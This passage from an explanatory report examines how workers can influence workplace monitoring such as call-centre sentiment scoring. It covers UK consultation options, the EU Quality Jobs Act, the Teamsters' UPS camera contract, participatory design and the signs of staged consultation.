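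Pannini and Benassi also found that workers seemed to feel less negative about sentiment analysis where they could easily challenge a score and a manager could correct it. This is plausible, because an unfair score matters less if somebody will fix it. But workplaces that allow challenges may also treat staff better in other ways, which could explain some of the difference. The interviews were also with union representatives, who hear more from people with complaints than from others. The finding is still useful to a firm deciding whether to spend money on persuasion or on an appeals process.

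An appeal gives the handler a say over one score, but not over whether the firm uses sentiment analysis or ties it to pay. A firm with good appeals could still have imposed the system on everybody. In the EU, the ban on emotion recognition at work would also apply if the software inferred handlers' emotions from their voices.

### Consulting and negotiating in British law

The UK government's 2026 consultation on workplace monitoring considered how far the law should go in giving staff a say. It used definitions from Acas, the public body that helps to resolve workplace disputes. In a consultation, an employer talks and listens to staff about changes that affect them. In a negotiation, the two sides discuss the matter to try to reach a documented agreement. If handlers object to losing points for silence, a manager can listen to them, keep the rule and still have consulted them. If she is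 negotiating, she has to look for a rule that both sides can agree to.

The government had said in its Plan to Make Work Pay that surveillance technologies should be subject to consultation and negotiation with unions or elected staff representatives. In July it put forward three options for England, Wales and Scotland, and said doing nothing was also possible.

| Option | What it would require of employers | What happens if an employer ignores it |
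|---|---|---|
| A. Statutory code of practice, with guidance | No new legal duties, but a published standard of good practice | A tribunal may adjust compensation by up to 25% if the worker wins another claim, such as unfair dismissal |
| B. Legal duty to consult and negotiate | Talks in good time with a union or elected representatives, aiming at agreement | Staff can go to a tribunal, which might award money but probably not stop the system |
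| C. Guidance | Nothing new | Nothing new |

The code would mostly help people who have already lost their jobs. The government's example is an employer that introduces keystroke logging without explaining its purpose, then uses the data to dismiss an employee. If the employee won £12,000 for unfair dismissal, the tribunal could add up to £3,000. A colleague who objects to the same software but keeps her job would usually have no claim in which the code would apply. Many platform workers lack employee status and could bring fewer kinds of claim. The government acknowledged that the code would not oblige anyone to consult.

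Only option B would fulfil the promise to make monitoring subject to negotiation. The employer would have to give representatives a genuine chance to influence the outcome, but could go ahead without their agreement. British law on mass redundancies already works this way. The government was considering two versions. In the lighter one, which would effectively be consultation, the employer would provide information, invite comments and record how it considered them. The stronger one would include minimum time periods and a duty to negotiate.

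When staff have no veto, it matters a good deal what happens after negotiations fail. The government asked whether the employer should then be able to proceed after discussing the concerns, or only after answering them in writing, pausing to offer alternatives or trying outside mediation. Another option was to require agreement in specified high-risk cases, which would bring British staff closer to the position of a German works council. The government also asked whether tribunals should be able to suspend a system until a proper consultation had taken place. This would give employers a strong reason to start talks early, because they can budget for a fine but would earn nothing from a suspended system.

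The government raised several objections to its own option B. Small firms may have nobody with the time or expertise to negotiate, and delay might discourage firms from adopting useful technology. A narrow definition of monitoring would tempt firms to buy systems just outside it. The most serious objection is that redundancy consultation suits a single event, while monitoring software arrives through pilots, updates and new features, so it can be unclear when a duty to talk begins.

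The government's suggested triggers partly answer this. The duty could apply when an employer begins using a system to assess performance or to decide on discipline, pay or dismissal. Call scoring would qualify once it affected bonuses, but a routine software update would not. Staff could also be allowed to start the process themselves. Under existing regulations, employers must set up arrangements for informing and consulting staff if 2% of the workforce asks, which is 20 people at a firm of 1,000. Those arrangements generally don't cover the routine adoption of workplace technology.

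The consultation closed on 30 September 2026, and the government said it would publish a response after analysing the answers. It was itself a good example of Arnstein's consultation rung, because employers, unions and members of the public could send in their views on whether employers should have to negotiate, but ministers would decide.

### The EU's Quality Jobs Act

The next change in European Union law may come from the Quality Jobs Act, a planned set of rules on working conditions. The European Parliament's resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, adopted in December 2025, urged the Commission to act on the subject. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management and AI at work among five priorities. This consultation with the European social partners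 (the organisations that represent employers and unions at EU level) ran from July to 28 September. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, a law firm's summary, noted that the Commission had not confirmed whether the result would be one directive or several.

The Commission had hoped to adopt its proposal in early December. *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026), a Slovak news report published by Teraz.sk on 7 December, gave 15 December as the new date and reported that trade unions were already asking the Commission to rework the text.

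Unions also want other things from the Act. On 1 December, 800 workers from construction, transport, hospitality and food rallied outside the Commission's headquarters in Brussels. According to the building workers' federation EFBWW, they demanded limits on subcontracting, rules for labour agencies and more inspections, and the organisers will judge the Act by whether it has binding rules on subcontracting and labour agencies. They have good reasons for these priorities, but a chapter on algorithmic management is easier to weaken when many of the Act's supporters care more about another chapter.

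Even a strong proposal would not help the call handler soon. The Parliament and the member states have to agree on it, and if it is a directive, each country then has to write it into national law. In December 2021 the Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive, which gives people who work through apps a right to information and consultation about automated management. Member states had until December 2026 to apply it. At that pace, rules proposed in December 2026 would bind employers at the end of 2031, and the firm might have replaced its call-scoring software twice by then.

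### Bargaining over cameras at UPS

American workers have no works councils, and most have no union, but unionized workers can negotiate over monitoring. The National Labor Relations Act requires employers to bargain in good faith with their workers' union over pay, hours and working conditions. In *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997), the board that enforces the Act held that this includes hidden surveillance cameras. If talks reach a genuine deadlock, the employer may usually impose its final offer, and the union's main response is to strike.

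The Teamsters, a union with about 340,000 members at the parcel company UPS, used this system in 2023 when drivers objected to cameras pointed at them in their cabs. In June, 97% of the members who voted authorised a strike. The five-year contract that followed barred UPS from recording drivers with these cameras but still let it film the road. In August, 86.3% of those voting approved the contract.

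A survey could have shown UPS that drivers disliked the cameras, but the company could have ignored the result without loss. It could not have done the same with the threat of a strike. The threat also let drivers refuse without anyone having to take the risk alone. A driver who refused to work with a camera running could expect discipline, while one who voted to authorise a strike acted with thousands of others. The drivers got an enforceable limit without having to persuade management that their objection was reasonable.

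Members voted on a package that included pay rises, so the result does not show that 86.3% of them supported the camera clause. Someone who cared only about money could have approved the contract without reading the rest. Some drivers might have preferred a camera that could clear them after a false accusation. The contract binds those drivers too, along with everyone who voted no. Under American law, a union chosen by a majority of a bargaining unit represents everyone in it, and since *J. I. Case v. NLRB* (1944) an employer has not been able to use individual contracts to undercut the collective one. So UPS could not get around the clause by asking a willing driver to sign a consent form.

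The union therefore has a much better answer to premise 5 than the firm of 1,000 has from its survey. Members elect the union's officers and vote on the contract, and the law requires the union to represent fairly even workers who opposed it. But few workers can do what the Teamsters did. Only about 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, and a strike puts less pressure on a call centre that can move its work to another state than on a company that has to deliver parcels in every town.

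### Designing the system together

Bargaining is better at setting limits on a firm's software than at improving it. A contract can forbid the firm from dismissing people over their scores, but someone still has to decide how the software should score a call. Suppose each call starts at 100 points and loses one for every five seconds of silence beyond the first 30. A call handler who says nothing for 80 seconds while a customer's file loads would lose ten points because the firm's database is slow. Any handler could have warned the firm about this, and an hour of joint work would produce a better rule, such as not counting silence while a file is loading.

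Designing workplace technology with the people who use it has a long history in Scandinavia. In the early 1970s, the Norwegian computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with a metalworkers' union to help its members understand and influence the computer systems employers were introducing. From 1981 to 1985, researchers on the UTOPIA project developed computer tools for newspaper production with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union. They built cardboard and plywood mock-ups so that printers could act out their work with machines that did not exist yet. In both cases a union took part from the start and had its own goals for the technology.

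More recent evidence on AI comes from Milanez (2025), *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, which reports a laboratory experiment for the OECD with employees of three German manufacturing firms. The experiment used a simulated algorithmic management system whose design could be changed, affecting both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives discussed the design and agreed on one that they judged would keep the productivity gains for the firm and improve the jobs of the people working under it.

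The two sides in the experiment had little trouble finding a design that both considered an improvement, which is evidence against the common assumption that any concession to workers makes a system less efficient. The experiment also tests something more useful than an acceptance survey does, because participants could change the system before saying what they thought of it.

The outcomes are the participants' own judgements, so the study does not show that a real factory would produce as much with the agreed design. The key points at the top of Aloisi and De Stefano's article omit this qualification and state that consultation in the experiment "preserved productivity gains while improving job quality". People may also be more generous when they negotiate over a simulation than when their own pay depends on the outcome. Milanez calls for further research with more participants, in other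 sectors and countries.

The German setting matters too, because people used to co-determination may find it easier to agree. A British call centre that copied the workshops without co-determination might get a different result. A useful follow-up would run the same experiment with and without a power to refuse, to see whether managers concede as much when workers lack that power.

### When participation is staged

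Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and colleagues warned in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) against "participation-washing", in which organisations involve ordinary people to make a system look fair. They distinguished three kinds of participation. Participation as work, such as labelling the data that a system learns from, is often unpaid and unrecognised. Participation as consultation is often brief and leaves the designers in control. Participation as justice means lasting relationships in which the people affected gain real power. Sloane and colleagues wanted organisations to recognise and pay for the work, fit consultation to each setting, and stop treating participation as something they can add to any system at the end.

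Call handlers can easily be doing the first kind of participation while being told it is the third. When a handler challenges a score and a manager corrects it, the vendor may use the correction to improve the software it sells to other firms. In a sense, the handler has helped design the system, but nobody asked her whether it should exist or shared the proceeds with her.

Employers have also long had a reason to stage participation, since it can make changes go more smoothly. *Overcoming Resistance to Change*, published by Lester Coch and John French in 1948, describes an experiment at an American pyjama factory where management regularly changed how people did their jobs and output fell afterwards. Groups of workers who helped to plan the details of a change recovered faster than a group that only received instructions, in which 17% quit within 40 days. The workers who took part had some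 influence over their new jobs, but the company had already decided that the jobs would change.

Current policy also promotes consultation partly as a way to increase adoption. The OECD recommends consulting workers about algorithmic management "to aid adoption and safeguard worker well-being". The UK government asked respondents whether good practice would improve "worker trust and buy-in". It is reasonable to want workers to trust a system that deserves it, and fixing what they complain about is often the best way to earn their trust. But if the purpose of a consultation is adoption, it has failed if the employer drops the system, even if that was the right decision.

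Asking staff afterwards whether they felt heard will not reveal whether a consultation was staged. In an experiment published in 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set students a work target. Some students could comment before the researchers set the target, some only after hearing that the decision was final, and some not at all. Those who commented beforehand thought the process fairest, but those who commented too late to change anything still thought it fairer than those who could not comment.

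Better evidence comes from what the participants could do and what changed. Suppose the firm of 1,000 holds six workshops on call scoring, which 60 of its 200 handlers attend, and then announces that it designed the system with its staff. The date of the vendor's contract helps show how much the handlers could influence. If the firm signed for three years in January and held the workshops in March, the handlers could perhaps have changed the settings, but they could not have stopped the purchase. If the firm had instead run a pilot that it could cancel at little cost, the purchase would still have been undecided during the workshops.

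Comparing the plan before and after the workshops can help show whether the handlers influenced it. A change is stronger evidence of influence if management gave up something it wanted, such as the link between scores and bonuses. Management could also make a concession that gives up nothing it wanted, for example by dropping webcam recording that came with the vendor's standard package but that it never intended to use, and present this as a response to the handlers' feedback. An unchanged plan does not prove that the workshops were staged, since the original plan might have been good, but management should then be able to show which proposals it received and why it rejected each one.

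It also matters who attended and whom they answered to. Handlers chosen by their team leaders, and meeting with them in the room, are likely to be polite. Handlers elected by their colleagues, with paid time to prepare, an adviser the vendor doesn't pay and a chance to talk without managers present, can disagree more easily and can report back. For the other 140 handlers, the UK government's questionnaire has a good question about whether workers have a "meaningful ability to shape, question or challenge decisions" about monitoring. It then asks those who answer yes what form this takes, which is more useful because a person with real influence can usually name an example.

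If the firm would have gone ahead even if all 60 handlers had said no, the process was a consultation, and the firm should call it that. An honest consultation can still improve a system and show people some respect.

A record of several consultations is easier to judge from outside than a single set of workshops. Suppose a firm has consulted staff on 12 monitoring systems in five years and introduced every one exactly as planned. If staff had good grounds for a change in only one case in five, and management had listened, the chance of all 12 going through unchanged would be 0.8 to the power of 12, or about 7%. The firm might have been lucky or unusually good at planning, but staff could reasonably suspect that it had decided each time before consulting them, and could reasonably decline to attend the next workshop.
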